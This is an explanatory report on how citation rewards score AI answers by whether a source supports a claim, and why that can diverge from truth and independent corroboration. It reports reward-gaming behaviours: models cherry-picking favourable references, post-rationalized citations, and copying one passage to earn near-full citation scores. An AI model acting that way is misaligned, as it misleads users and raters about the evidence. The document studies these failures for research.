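# Citation rewards and independent corroboration: what AI systems learn when they are scored on whether a source supports a claim

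## What does a citation reward measure, and what is independent corroboration?

Many AI systems now answer factual questions with citations, which link a sentence to a web page or to a passage in a document. These systems are built on language models, programs that generate text and can state false things as fluently as true ones. A citation lets a reader check the sentence against its source. Human checking is slow and expensive, so developers have automated it with a second program that assesses whether the cited passage supports the sentence. The resulting score is a citation reward when developers use it to train a model or to choose among its answers.

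A cited source supports a sentence when its text backs up what the sentence says. Corroboration requires two or more sources that agree on a claim without one having taken it from another. Readers who see several citations after a sentence may assume that it has both support and corroboration.

### How a system produces a cited answer

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) sets out a standard form of the task in ALCE, a benchmark for comparing systems that cite. The system receives a question and a large collection of texts divided into 100-word passages. A retriever, a search program that ranks passages by how well they match the question, picks the top hundred. Only a few of these fit into the model's input, so in the basic version the model reads the top three to five, which are numbered, with an instruction to write an answer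 and cite passages as it goes. Each sentence of the answer can cite up to three passages by number.

Gao and colleagues also tested the opposite order, in which the model answers from memory and a program then attaches the best-matching passage to each sentence. With ChatGPT and a set of ambiguous factual questions, the answers from memory were nearly as accurate, containing 38.3% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% when the model was given passages first. But the attached passages supported only 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model was given passages first.

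Newer systems called deep research agents are language models that search and read over many steps and then write a report with citations. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses at each step whether to reason in writing, call a search tool, cite or answer. The tools return snippets, which are short extracts with identifiers, and the model links its claims to these identifiers. Such an agent selects its evidence first through the queries it writes and then through the snippets it chooses to cite, and a reward can influence either choice.

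### How a score becomes a reward

The simplest method is to generate several answers and keep the best. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, which is the share of sentences supported by their cited passages taken together. Recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%. Part of that rise came from using the same score to select and grade the answers, although human raters also found the citations better. Accuracy did not improve, as the share of expected answers was 40.2% with this selection and 40.4% without it.

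Unlike selection, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring procedure gives each a number, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Shao and colleagues trained their agent this way. The main score comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to the particular question. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) applies them to the finished text. The agent also receives a citation reward. To compute it, a program extracts the claims from the answer and joins the snippets cited for each one. The judge model then rates whether the snippets support the claim fully, partially or not at all, and whether they are relevant to it.

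Later rewards for agents use much the same check. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge is instructed to assess whether a snippet supports a statement, and to give the top rating only when most of the statement's information comes from the snippet. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a reward that breaks a multi-step question into small factual statements. The agent earns credit for a statement when it has identified the people or things concerned and cited web content that supports the statement. A further step checks that the supported statements link up to the final answer. To judge support, each of these schemes compares a claim with the text cited for it, without checking whether that text merely repeats another source.

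### Attribution: what holds "according to" a source

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the relation that these scores approximate, in a framework called "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. A system produces a sentence *s* along with *P*, one or more parts of a larger body of text, such as paragraphs from Wikipedia. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

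In the main example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes the test because a hearer can work out his age from the two dates, although the paragraph never mentions it. The sentence "He was 25 years old" must first be restated with his name and the occasion, since nobody can judge a claim without knowing whom it is about.

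Rashkin and colleagues split the judgement into two stages. Annotators first read the output without the source and decide whether they understand all of it. They then see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the output, so a single unsupported detail makes the answer "no". People can apply this test fairly consistently, at least after training. Five annotators judged each example, and across four datasets pairs of annotators agreed on attribution in 88% to 92% of cases.

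In this framework, Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is true in absolute terms, and they leave the quality of the source to separate measures. If the paragraph had given the wrong year for Harrison's birth, an answer with the resulting wrong age would have passed. They call checking against a known source "a necessary but not sufficient step" towards good generated text. Gao and colleagues tied their automatic score to this framework by replacing the hearer with an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. A positive verdict means only that the sentence follows from the cited passages, which may themselves be wrong.

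### Four properties of a cited claim

A reader who relies on a cited claim may care whether the claim is true, whether its source supports it, whether the model relied on that source when writing the claim, and whether independent sources, cited or not, agree with it. None of these guarantees any other. A made-up example, a bridge that opened in 1931, can illustrate this.

| What happened | Is the claim true? | Does the cited source support it? | Did the model rely on that source? | Do independent sources agree on it? |
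|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single unpublished letter records the opening in 1931. The model guesses 1931 and cites a page about the river that has no dates. | Yes | No | No | No |
| A single website misprints the year as 1913. The model guesses 1913, then finds the website and cites it. | No | Yes | No | No |
| A page dates the engineer's plans to 1913. The model misreads it, writes that the bridge opened in 1913 and cites the page. | No | No | Yes | No |
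| Two diarists who never met both misremember the year as 1930. The model guesses 1930 and cites the page about the river. | No | No | No | Yes |

One of the human-written answers in the study by Rashkin and colleagues dates the musical *Carousel* to 1945. The year is correct, but the accompanying passage is about Liverpool football club and its anthem and does not give the year, so the annotators marked the answer as not attributable. Conversely, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation when the cited document is itself wrong.

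Reliance is the hardest of the four to observe. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. The model writes "Berlin" because it learned the answer in training, then cites a retrieved passage that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The citation is correct, and the output is identical to what a model would have written by reading the passage first. A judge that only compares the claim with the passage cannot tell the two cases apart.

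Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked for the difference by altering the passages a model could cite. They gave a small open model five passages per question and required one citation per sentence. Then they copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, left the original source in place, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had cited an article on Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. After the change, it cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

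Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57%, but they used a much larger model and lacked the control that Khan and Bhuyan added, so the figures are hard to compare. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading, that a model told to answer from the passages might cite the altered one because it now contains the words of the claim. The rates are best taken as a sign of shallow matching rather than as a direct count of sources that the model ignored. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers, showed no detectable improvement, and the test would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

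### When several sources count as one

A source is independent when its statement does not derive from another cited source or from an origin that they share. Two people who each saw a traffic accident are independent sources, but if one of them only heard about it from the other, they count as one source. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence root" for the origin of a document's support for a claim. Documents on different websites can share a root.

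This appears to be common in practice. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, that had already passed an automatic check for correctness. In 85 of them (33.2%), the pages cited for the central claim traced back to a single source. Only four failed because they lacked a second supporting source. Another 32 did not address a conflict among the documents the search had returned. These figures cover one product and do not show that the answers were wrong, but they suggest that having several citations is a poor guide to whether anyone has independently confirmed a claim.

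The number of roots matters because repetition provides less information than new evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three AI agents that share a model family or a collection of documents may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages suggest. Combining such messages reliably requires knowing where each came from, which often can't be determined from a claim and a passage alone. Zhao and colleagues have trained a reward model that assesses roots, unlike the citation rewards in *DR Tulu* and *DEEPRUBRIC*.

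### An example: supplement S and the common cold

Suppose that a user asks a deep research agent about an invented supplement, S, and the agent considers the claim "supplement S shortens colds". Four passages bear on it:

- **Passage A** reports a trial in which people who took S recovered sooner.
- **Passage B** reports a separate trial, by another team with other patients, that agrees with A.
- **Passage B2** is a news rewrite of A. It has its own headline and web address but no data of its own.
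- **Passage C** reports a larger trial that found no effect.

A, B and B2 all pass the "according to" test because each supports the claim. An answer that cites A and B has two roots and therefore provides corroboration. An answer that cites A and B2 has the same number of citations but only one root, and a judge that checks only for support has no reason to prefer the first answer.

Passage C fails the test for this claim, but the agent could add the sentence "A larger trial found no effect" and cite C for it with full support. An answer that reports both results can thus be as well supported, sentence by sentence, as one that mentions only the favourable trials. The one-sided answer also passes, even though leaving C out would be cherry-picking, because the check covers only the sentences that the agent wrote. A larger trial usually deserves more weight, but it may have flaws of its own,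 so C does not settle the matter by itself.

Whether a citation reward gives a model reason to cite each of these passages depends on the scoring formula, particularly on how it treats a second supporting passage. Whether the model has reason to look for them depends on what it gains from one query rather than another. A search for "S shortens colds" may bring up A and its rewrite, while a search for "S no effect trial" is more likely to find C. Shao and colleagues include a small reward for searching, but it counts valid queries up to a limit of three, so both searches earn the same. However, a language model writes their rubrics partly from documents that a search has retrieved, and if C is among those documents, a rubric may well require the answer to mention it. An agent could therefore learn to report the opposing trial because of the rubric rather than the citation reward, and a study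 of such an agent would have to separate the two influences.

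## Why were models rewarded for support rather than truth?

Developers who reward support usually want true answers. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, a post on the motivation for the WebGPT system, proposes building language models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods" and describes WebGPT as an early attempt. Training such a model requires a score for each answer, but open-ended questions rarely come with an answer key, so someone has to judge the answers. This often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

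OpenAI published WebGPT in December 2021, and Google's DeepMind followed with GopherCite in March 2022. Both companies asked human raters to judge whether the sources a model supplied supported its answer, which was easier than establishing whether the answer was true. Newer models have since replaced both systems, and judge models now do much of the raters' work, but later citation rewards still score support rather than truth.

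### How OpenAI trained WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received the question, the text at its current place on the page and a summary of its earlier actions. It replied with a command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting. Quoting a passage saved it as a reference, along with the page's title and domain name. When the browsing ended, the model wrote its answer using only the question and the saved references, so it no longer had access to passages it had read but not quoted.

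Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors first used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and the model learned to imitate them. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers. For each answer, they read the references, rated their trustworthiness, and could mark how well each claim was supported and how relevant it was. Finally, they recorded which answer they preferred overall.

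The guidance for this last judgement made unsupported information the first consideration, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the core question. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues thought independent research would be difficult and subjective, so they did not require contractors to do any.

Only the overall preference went into the training. From about 16,000 of the comparisons, a reward model learned to give each answer a number, R, based on the question, the answer and its references. The difference between two numbers sets the predicted chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

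P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer one point ahead has a chance of about 73%. The ratings of trustworthiness and of individual claims could affect the reward only by influencing the contractor's final verdict.

The team used the reward model for reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that imitated the contractors. They also used it to select answers, generating up to 64 and keeping the one with the highest reward. Raters preferred the reinforcement-trained model to the imitating model 58% of the time, and the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitating model 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little, so the main version of WebGPT relied on imitation and selection. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human contractors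 56% of the time.

### The case for judging support

Nakano and colleagues argue for references because claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and they consider it much easier to judge how well a set of sources supports such a claim than to judge whether it is true. A rater who knows nothing about medicine could still read a trial report and decide whether it says that supplement S shortens colds.

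The researchers also expected raters to agree more often about support than about truth, because it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for checking support. A reward model needs more data to learn from raters who contradict one another. Two contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons, and contractors agreed with the researchers on 74%, with half credit where one person chose a tie and the other did not. Raters choosing between two answers at random would agree about half the time. The judgements were therefore moderately consistent, but without a matching figure for raters who worked without references, we can't tell how much the references helped.

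The remaining reason is transparency. Anyone can inspect the searches and clicks that led to an answer, and users can follow up the sources themselves. Neither is possible when a model answers from memory.

However, judging support does not remove the need to judge sources. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI listed several questions it had found hard to settle, including what makes a source reliable and which claims are too obvious to need a source. OpenAI doubted that the model had learned much of the nuance in the company's decisions.

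Nakano and colleagues do not list independence among their criteria. They print WebGPT's answer to a randomly chosen question about why some words are "bad". The model had saved five extracts, three of them from one page on Vermont Public Radio's website. The answer cites two, both from that page. A contractor following the guidance could reasonably have judged the answer well supported, although it drew on a single source.

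### The first warning about cherry-picking

In the same paper, Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". The labelers, who were the contractors, saw only the references the model had saved, so nothing on the screen would reveal that it had left out a contrary study. An answer that included the study might even lose the comparison if it seemed less clear or useful than a confident answer with favourable references.

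They expected the problem to grow with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions. OpenAI likewise wrote in its announcement that having models cite sources would eventually "not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy". Users face a similar difficulty, because citations make an answer look more authoritative and may lead them to rely on it too much.

The paper reports, as one early sign of cherry-picking, that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. The question "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" assumes that the landing was fake, and a model that looks for reasons will tend to find pages by people who share that assumption. But the reward may not be the cause of this behaviour. The wording of a question shapes the search regardless of the reward, and Nakano and colleagues say that WebGPT inherited biases from GPT-3 that affected how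 it searched and what it included.

In a small experiment on this behaviour, described in an appendix, the researchers chose 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions, and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, the sceptical question was "Could the moon landing really be fake?" and the neutral one was "When did the moon landing happen?" Three sizes of WebGPT answered all 60 questions. The researchers checked the central or specific claims in each answer, and labelled the answer inaccurate if more than about a quarter of those claims could not be easily verified. They also recorded whether the answer endorsed or rejected the belief.

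Questions that affirmed a belief tended to produce inaccurate answers more often, although Nakano and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because the sample was small. They found no clear evidence that a question's wording affected whether the answer endorsed the belief. All three models produced more answers that rejected the beliefs than endorsed them, and this tendency was stronger in the larger models.

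This is weak support for the warning. The largest model also had the strongest selection by reward, keeping the best of 64 answers while the smallest kept the best of four, so the results do not fit well with the simple explanation that more selection produces more agreement with the user. But size and selection changed together and could have had opposite effects. The researchers also did not examine whether the references were one-sided, or compare these models with versions that had no reward. In 2021, the case for expecting cherry-picking rested mainly on reasoning about the incentive.

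### GopherCite and the single quote

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) narrowed the rater's task further in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their system, GopherCite, was a version of DeepMind's language model Gopher that answered each question with a short claim and one verbatim quote. A program sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search and passed text from the resulting pages to the model. GopherCite could choose among these pages, but it could not steer the search towards pages that supported its answer, as WebGPT could.

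The model wrote the claim first, then the title of a page, then the quote, so it picked a quote to go with an answer it had already written. Software could restrict the quote to words that appeared in the retrieved text, so the model could not invent evidence. But Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the quote reflects the model's reason for the claim, a problem that Wallat and colleagues later called post-rationalization.

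Raters saw two answers to the same question, each with its quote and page title, and considered two properties:

- **Plausible** meant that the answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply, as if in a conversation.
- **Supported** meant that the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer failed if the rater needed extra information or happened to know that it was false.

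This definition is stricter than the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues, because a rater has to be convinced of the answer itself. But raters had few ways to judge that well. The interface hid the web address, and the instructions ruled out outside searches and told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. If only one answer was both plausible and supported, raters were to prefer it. Otherwise they could choose freely, though the instructions suggested favouring answers that required less reading, for instance because the evidence was shorter. The format didn't allow a second quote, and adding one would have counted against an answer on this criterion.

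Menick and colleagues then trained a reward model on about 33,000 comparisons, most of them rated by people and the rest adapted from a fact-checking dataset. The model learned to predict which answer a rater would prefer and whether an answer was both supported and plausible. It received the question, the answer and the quote, but not the rest of the retrieved text, so that it had the same material as a human rater. The reward therefore could not account for a sentence just after the quote that reversed its meaning, or for another search result that contradicted the answer.

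The reward improved what it measured. On a filtered set of factual questions that people typed into Google, reinforcement learning raised the share of supported and plausible first answers from 50.4% to 60.9%. Choosing the best of 64 answers from the model without reinforcement learning brought the share to 80.0%. On ELI5 questions, the best version reached 66.9%. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure could be off by six to eight percentage points.

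### Supported but not true

Menick and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions, to test whether supported answers were also true. They tested a version of GopherCite that was trained on highly rated examples, without reinforcement learning, and used the reward model to choose the best of 16 answers. Raters judged the same answers in two separate exercises. In one, they saw the quote and judged whether the answer was supported and plausible under the usual definitions. In the other, they saw the answer without its quote, alongside the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and informative.

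| Share of answers rated | Gopher without citations | GopherCite, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and plausible | Not applicable | 59.3% |
| Truthful and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% |
| Truthful | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Informative | 82.2% | 96.9% |

In the first exercise, 59.3% of the answers were rated supported and plausible, but only 22.4% were rated truthful, so at least 36.9% were supported and plausible without being rated truthful. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was almost the same as plain Gopher's. The fall in truthful answers is harder to interpret because the benchmark counts "I don't know" as truthful but uninformative. Plain Gopher gave more uninformative answers, which would have raised its truthfulness score.

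When asked "what does drinking red bull give you?", GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the energy drink's slogan, "it gives you wings". Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, although it is literally false. The same evidence would have supported a true answer, such as "According to its slogan, Red Bull gives you wings".

Menick and colleagues attribute the error partly to what people publish. A model that has to quote its evidence can't support the true answer if no page in the search results states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow. The slogan is easy to find and close enough to the false claim for a rater to accept it as evidence. The format can work well when someone has published a correction. When asked what percentage of the brain a human typically uses, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the myth that people use only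 10%.

The raters also departed from their instructions to reject any answer they knew to be false. Their comments suggest that they noticed the problem, and Menick and colleagues argue that the format encouraged them to read "supported" loosely. Better instructions might therefore have closed some of the gap, but they would have helped less with false claims that raters had no reason to doubt.

TruthfulQA is also an unusual test, with questions meant to elicit wrong answers. Some of GopherCite's evidence was metaphor, satire or fiction. For example, GopherCite said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The gap of 37 percentage points therefore does not measure the error rate on ordinary questions.

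WebGPT did better on the same benchmark. Its largest version's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. Nakano and colleagues found that every size of WebGPT beat the GPT-3 models on both measures. They attribute this to an incentive to prefer reliable sources, which came from Bing's filtering and their instructions to raters. The two systems used different base models and rating procedures, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that rewarding support can go together with more truthful answers when raters also consider source quality. WebGPT did quote some very poor sources, and it told one questioner that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

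### What a single quote leaves out

The Red Bull error is easy to spot because most readers know the answer. Menick and colleagues also describe a less visible failure, in which a model cites one study and the reader does not know that several others failed to replicate it. The quote may be accurate and the study real, but the answer still misrepresents the evidence. For supplement S, GopherCite could quote the favourable trial in passage A, but because it gives only one quote, it could not also include the separate trial in passage B, which agrees with A, or the larger trial in passage C.

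When a society has no consensus on a question, a model can find a quote supporting one view and present that view as fact. It can do the same with a majority opinion. Restricting the model to approved sources would not solve this, because even Wikipedia contains errors and biases, and no approved list would cover every claim of interest.

Some claims are hard to support with a short quote. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a model would have to check every president's occupations. Menick and colleagues also mention statistical claims, such as one about the share of Wikipedia articles on plants that contain the word "foam". These claims may follow from a collection of documents without appearing in any of them. A reward that requires a short supporting quote discourages such answers even when they are true.

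The teams suggested several remedies. In *GopherCite*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) propose letting the model ask whether the user wants a literal answer or one that is true within a Red Bull advertisement. That would help with ambiguous questions, but a user who has never heard of the failed replications would not know to ask about them.

Both papers suggested using an opponent to counter cherry-picking. Nakano and colleagues suggested debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim. Menick and colleagues proposed an agent that selects evidence against the claim and uses further quotes to show that a quote is misleading. Such an agent could also help with the claim about presidents, which would stand if the agent found no counterexample. For supplement S, an opponent would have a reason to look for passage C. Neither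 team's raters would have noticed if the model had left that passage out. Both teams trained and tested their systems without an opponent.

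## What does a second or an opposing source do to a citation score?

GopherCite gave one quote per answer, so its raters never had to judge how much a second source added. Many later systems can attach several passages to one sentence, and scoring them automatically requires a formula that covers the whole set. Suppose a sentence about supplement S already cites passage A, the favourable trial, and the system adds passage B, a separate trial that agrees with it. The score can stay the same, rise, or fall to zero, depending on the formula.

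### How ALCE scores a set of citations

Several later papers build on the formulas in ALCE, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues. Write E(X, s) = 1 if its entailment model judges that text X implies sentence s, and E(X, s) = 0 if not. Let K be the set of passages that s cites. The program joins the passages in K into one text and computes the sentence's citation recall:

recall(s) = 1 if K contains at least one passage and E(K, s) = 1; otherwise 0

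An answer's recall is the average of its sentences' scores. The program joins the passages first, so a sentence can pass even when no single passage supports all of it.

Citation precision is a score for each citation. A passage k counts as irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- E(k, s) = 0, meaning that the passage does not support the sentence by itself.
- E(K without k, s) = 1, meaning that the other cited passages support the sentence without it.

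precision(k) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and k is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

An answer's precision is the average score of its citations. If the passages cited for a sentence together fail to support it, each of those citations scores zero.

Gao and colleagues write that their precision score "does not require citing a minimal set". They point out that human writers often cite redundant sources to add credibility, and that readers may welcome several citations for an important claim such as medical advice. They still capped citations at three per sentence, because they found that more usually did not help.

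"Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations" tested whether a system could earn high citation scores without answering well. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, it used the top retrieved passage as the answer and cited that passage as its own source. Citation recall and precision were both 99.4%, compared with a recall of 73.6% for ChatGPT. Answers using only the passage's first two sentences scored 98.7% on both.

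The benchmark's other measures penalized these shortcuts. The full passage scored 20.8 for fluency, compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT, partly because it was much longer than a human answer. The two-sentence version was fluent but contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. If a developer used the citation scores alone as a reward, a system could earn almost full marks by copying from one page and would gain nothing by opening a second.

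### Scoring the passages about supplement S

The table below applies the ALCE formulas to one-sentence answers about supplement S. As before, B2 is a news rewrite of A, and C is a larger trial that found no effect. The scores assume that the entailment model classifies each passage correctly when given that passage alone.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| S shortens colds. | A | 1 | 1 |
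| S shortens colds. | A and B | 1 | 1 |
| S shortens colds. | A and B2 | 1 | 1 |
| S shortens colds. | A and C, if the model still accepts the claim | 1 | 1/2 |
| S shortens colds. | A and C, if the model rejects the claim | 0 | 0 |
| One trial found an effect, a larger one did not. | A and C | 1 | 1 |

Adding B doesn't change the score. B can't raise it because A had already earned full marks. B doesn't lower it either, because a source that could support the claim alone isn't counted as irrelevant, even if the claim would still be supported without it. The rewrite, B2, is scored exactly the same way as the separate trial.

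Passage C lowers the score when the system cites it for the unqualified claim. The entailment model has only two outputs, so a trial that contradicts the claim gets the same 0 as an unrelated page. It is hard to predict whether the model would classify the claim as supported by A and C together. If it does, C counts as irrelevant and precision drops to one half. If it doesn't, recall and precision both drop to zero.

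That penalty is partly reasonable, because stating flatly that S shortens colds misrepresents the two trials. The system can avoid it by reporting both results, as in the last row. Neither passage alone supports that whole sentence, so both citations are necessary and get full marks. But the system also gets full marks if it drops C and keeps the flat claim, which takes one fewer search, so finding C doesn't raise its score.

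Even the balanced sentence can lose marks by accident. Trial reports often describe earlier research, so if C summarised the trial in A, C could support the whole sentence by itself. A would then count as irrelevant, even though it is the original report.

Independence could affect the score if the sentence claimed it. "Two separate trials found that S shortens colds" should fail when it cites A and B2, provided that the rewrite contains enough detail for the entailment model to detect that both describe the same trial. A system can avoid this check by not mentioning how many trials there were.

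### When a second source supports part of a sentence

ALCE is stricter about redundant sources when a sentence makes more than one claim. Suppose another passage, D, reports that S rarely causes side effects, and the system writes "S shortens colds and rarely causes side effects". Citing A and D earns full marks because each supports one half of the sentence. If the system also cites B, the other trial with a favourable result, precision falls from 1 to 1/3. A becomes irrelevant because it cannot support the whole sentence alone, and B and D can support it without A. B is irrelevant for the same reason, so only D counts.

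Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because their entailment model cannot detect partial support. They compared the program's judgements with those of human raters, who could mark a citation as partially supporting a sentence. The raters agreed with only 66.1% of the program's "irrelevant" labels, so about a third of these penalties were undeserved by the raters' standard. Overall, the program matched the raters on 77.6% of precision judgements and 85.1% of recall judgements.

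As an alternative, Gao and colleagues describe a rule that Liu, Zhang and Liang used with human raters in 2023. A citation counts if it fully supports the sentence. It also counts if it supports part of the sentence and all the citations together support the whole, but none does alone. Under this rule, A, B and D would all count. Gao and colleagues could not automate the rule because they knew of no model that could judge partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. Later judge models, such as the one in Shao and colleagues' reward, grade partial support.

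*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule that needs only yes-or-no verdicts. A citation is relevant if it supports the sentence alone, or if some of the other citations support the sentence only when it is added to them. D alone does not support the sentence about colds and side effects, but A and D together do, so A counts as relevant. B counts for the same reason, and precision stays at 1.

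Their paper gives the example of two references that contain the same information, and states that ALCE may judge both irrelevant. That is true of the two-part sentence, but not of "S shortens colds", where ALCE already accepts both A and B. The redefinition therefore removes a penalty for redundancy but adds no reward for it, and the rewrite B2 benefits as much as B.

The printed formula omits the text's requirement that the other citations fall short by themselves, and this matters for opposing sources. Suppose the entailment model accepts "S shortens colds" after reading A and C together. Under the text, C is irrelevant because A was already enough, but under the formula C could count as relevant simply because adding it to A did not overturn the verdict. A developer who implemented the formula literally could credit almost any passage cited alongside a sufficient one.

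Qian and colleagues also changed recall so that the average excludes any uncited sentence that the retrieved passages together do not support. They wanted to avoid penalizing common knowledge and phrases such as "Next, I will answer the question". But the exemption also covers invented facts that the model leaves uncited.

Qian and colleagues report both versions of the scores for seven models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision rose from 51.9% under their version of the ALCE rule to 67.6% under the new one on ASQA, and from 24.9% to 47.2% on ELI5. But on a third dataset, precision fell for several models that had additional training, including from 80.5% to 72.9% for Qwen2-7B. By the definitions in the two papers, any citation that passes in ALCE should also pass under the redefined rule, so the falls probably come from differences in averaging or implementation, and the figures do not reliably show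 how often ALCE penalises redundant sources. Qian and colleagues say that the choice between concise and comprehensive citation depends on the situation, and do not claim that their rule is always better.

### A rule under which corroboration scores zero

Li and Ng (2024) describe the citation scores in *Think&Cite* as those of ALCE, but the precision rule they print is stricter. A citation counts only if all the cited passages together support the sentence and the passages left after removing that citation do not. ALCE also accepts a citation whose passage supports the sentence alone, even if the other passages would be enough without it.

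Li and Ng combine precision and recall into one number, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the sentence "S shortens colds" cites only trial A, removing A leaves no evidence for the claim, so the citation counts. Precision, recall and F1 are all 1. If the sentence cites both trial A and trial B, removing either one leaves the other, which still supports the claim. Neither citation counts, so precision is 0, and adding a trial that agrees with the first has lowered F1 from 1 to 0.

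Under this rule, adding a trial that contradicts the claim lowers the score by a third, while adding one that confirms it lowers the score to zero. This difference is probably unintended. If the sentence cites A and the opposing trial C, and the entailment model still classifies it as supported, A counts because C alone would not support the claim. Precision is then 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. The balanced sentence citing A and C keeps an F1 of 1 because both passages are needed to support it.

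The penalty is smaller in a longer answer. Four well-supported sentences with one citation each have an F1 of 1. If one of them gains a second sufficient source, three of the five citations count, and F1 falls to 0.75.

Li and Ng use this number to guide a search while a model is answering. At each step, the model writes a query, retrieves three passages and drafts the next sentence with its citations. The search forms a tree, with up to three new branches from each point. The system scores the answer so far by adding the F1 to a separate measure of text quality, and uses these scores to decide which branches to extend. A branch that cites A and B can therefore score lower than one that cites A alone, unless its text quality is rated much higher.

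Li and Ng use the model "without performing any fine-tuning", so any bias against a second source would affect only the answers that the search selects.

With GPT-4o on ASQA, removing the citation reward from the search lowered citation recall from 89.5% to 81.3% and precision from 87.1% to 80.4%. The reward clearly affected which answers the search selected, but these averages do not show whether it discouraged corroboration. One worked example in the paper contains a sentence citing two passages, which the printed rule would favour only if the sentence needed both. The penalty also depends on the software following the printed rule, since ALCE's own precision formula would give the sentence citing A and B full marks.

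### Removing sources from the model's input

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, do without an entailment model. Their reward comes from the language model that wrote the answer, and depends on how likely that model is to write the same sentence when it has different parts of the source text. They compute it in two parts:

- The **probability drop** is the fall in the sentence's log-probability when the program deletes the cited text from the input. A large drop suggests that the model needed the citation.
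- The **probability hold** compares the sentence's log-probability given only the cited text with its log-probability given the full input. A high value suggests that the citation was sufficient.

The log-probability given the full input appears in both parts with opposite signs, so it cancels out when they are added:

reward = log P(sentence | cited text only) − log P(sentence | input without the cited text)

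The second term gives the model a reason to cite every supporting source. If the program deletes A but leaves B in the input, the model can still write the sentence from B, so the drop is small. The example below illustrates this for "S shortens colds" with made-up probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Passages in the input | Cited | P given only the cited text | P without the cited text | Reward |
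|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A | 20% | 1% | 3.0 |
| A, B and C | A | 20% | 10% | 0.7 |
| A, B and C | A and B | 25% | 1% | 3.2 |
| A, B and C | A, B and C | 12% | 3% | 1.4 |

When B is in the input, citing it raises the reward from 0.7 to 3.2. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result, but the effect should occur whenever the model can produce the sentence from either source. The same should hold for B2, because a rewrite left in the input also lets the model repeat the claim.

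The formula rewards citing B once the system has found it, but gives little reward for searching for it. In the example, a system that has only A and C already scores 3.0, so finding and citing B adds only 0.2. Finding B and failing to cite it lowers the score by 2.3. If a developer used this formula for a search agent, the agent might do almost as well by never looking for a second source. SelfCite does not have this problem, because its model works with documents already in the input.

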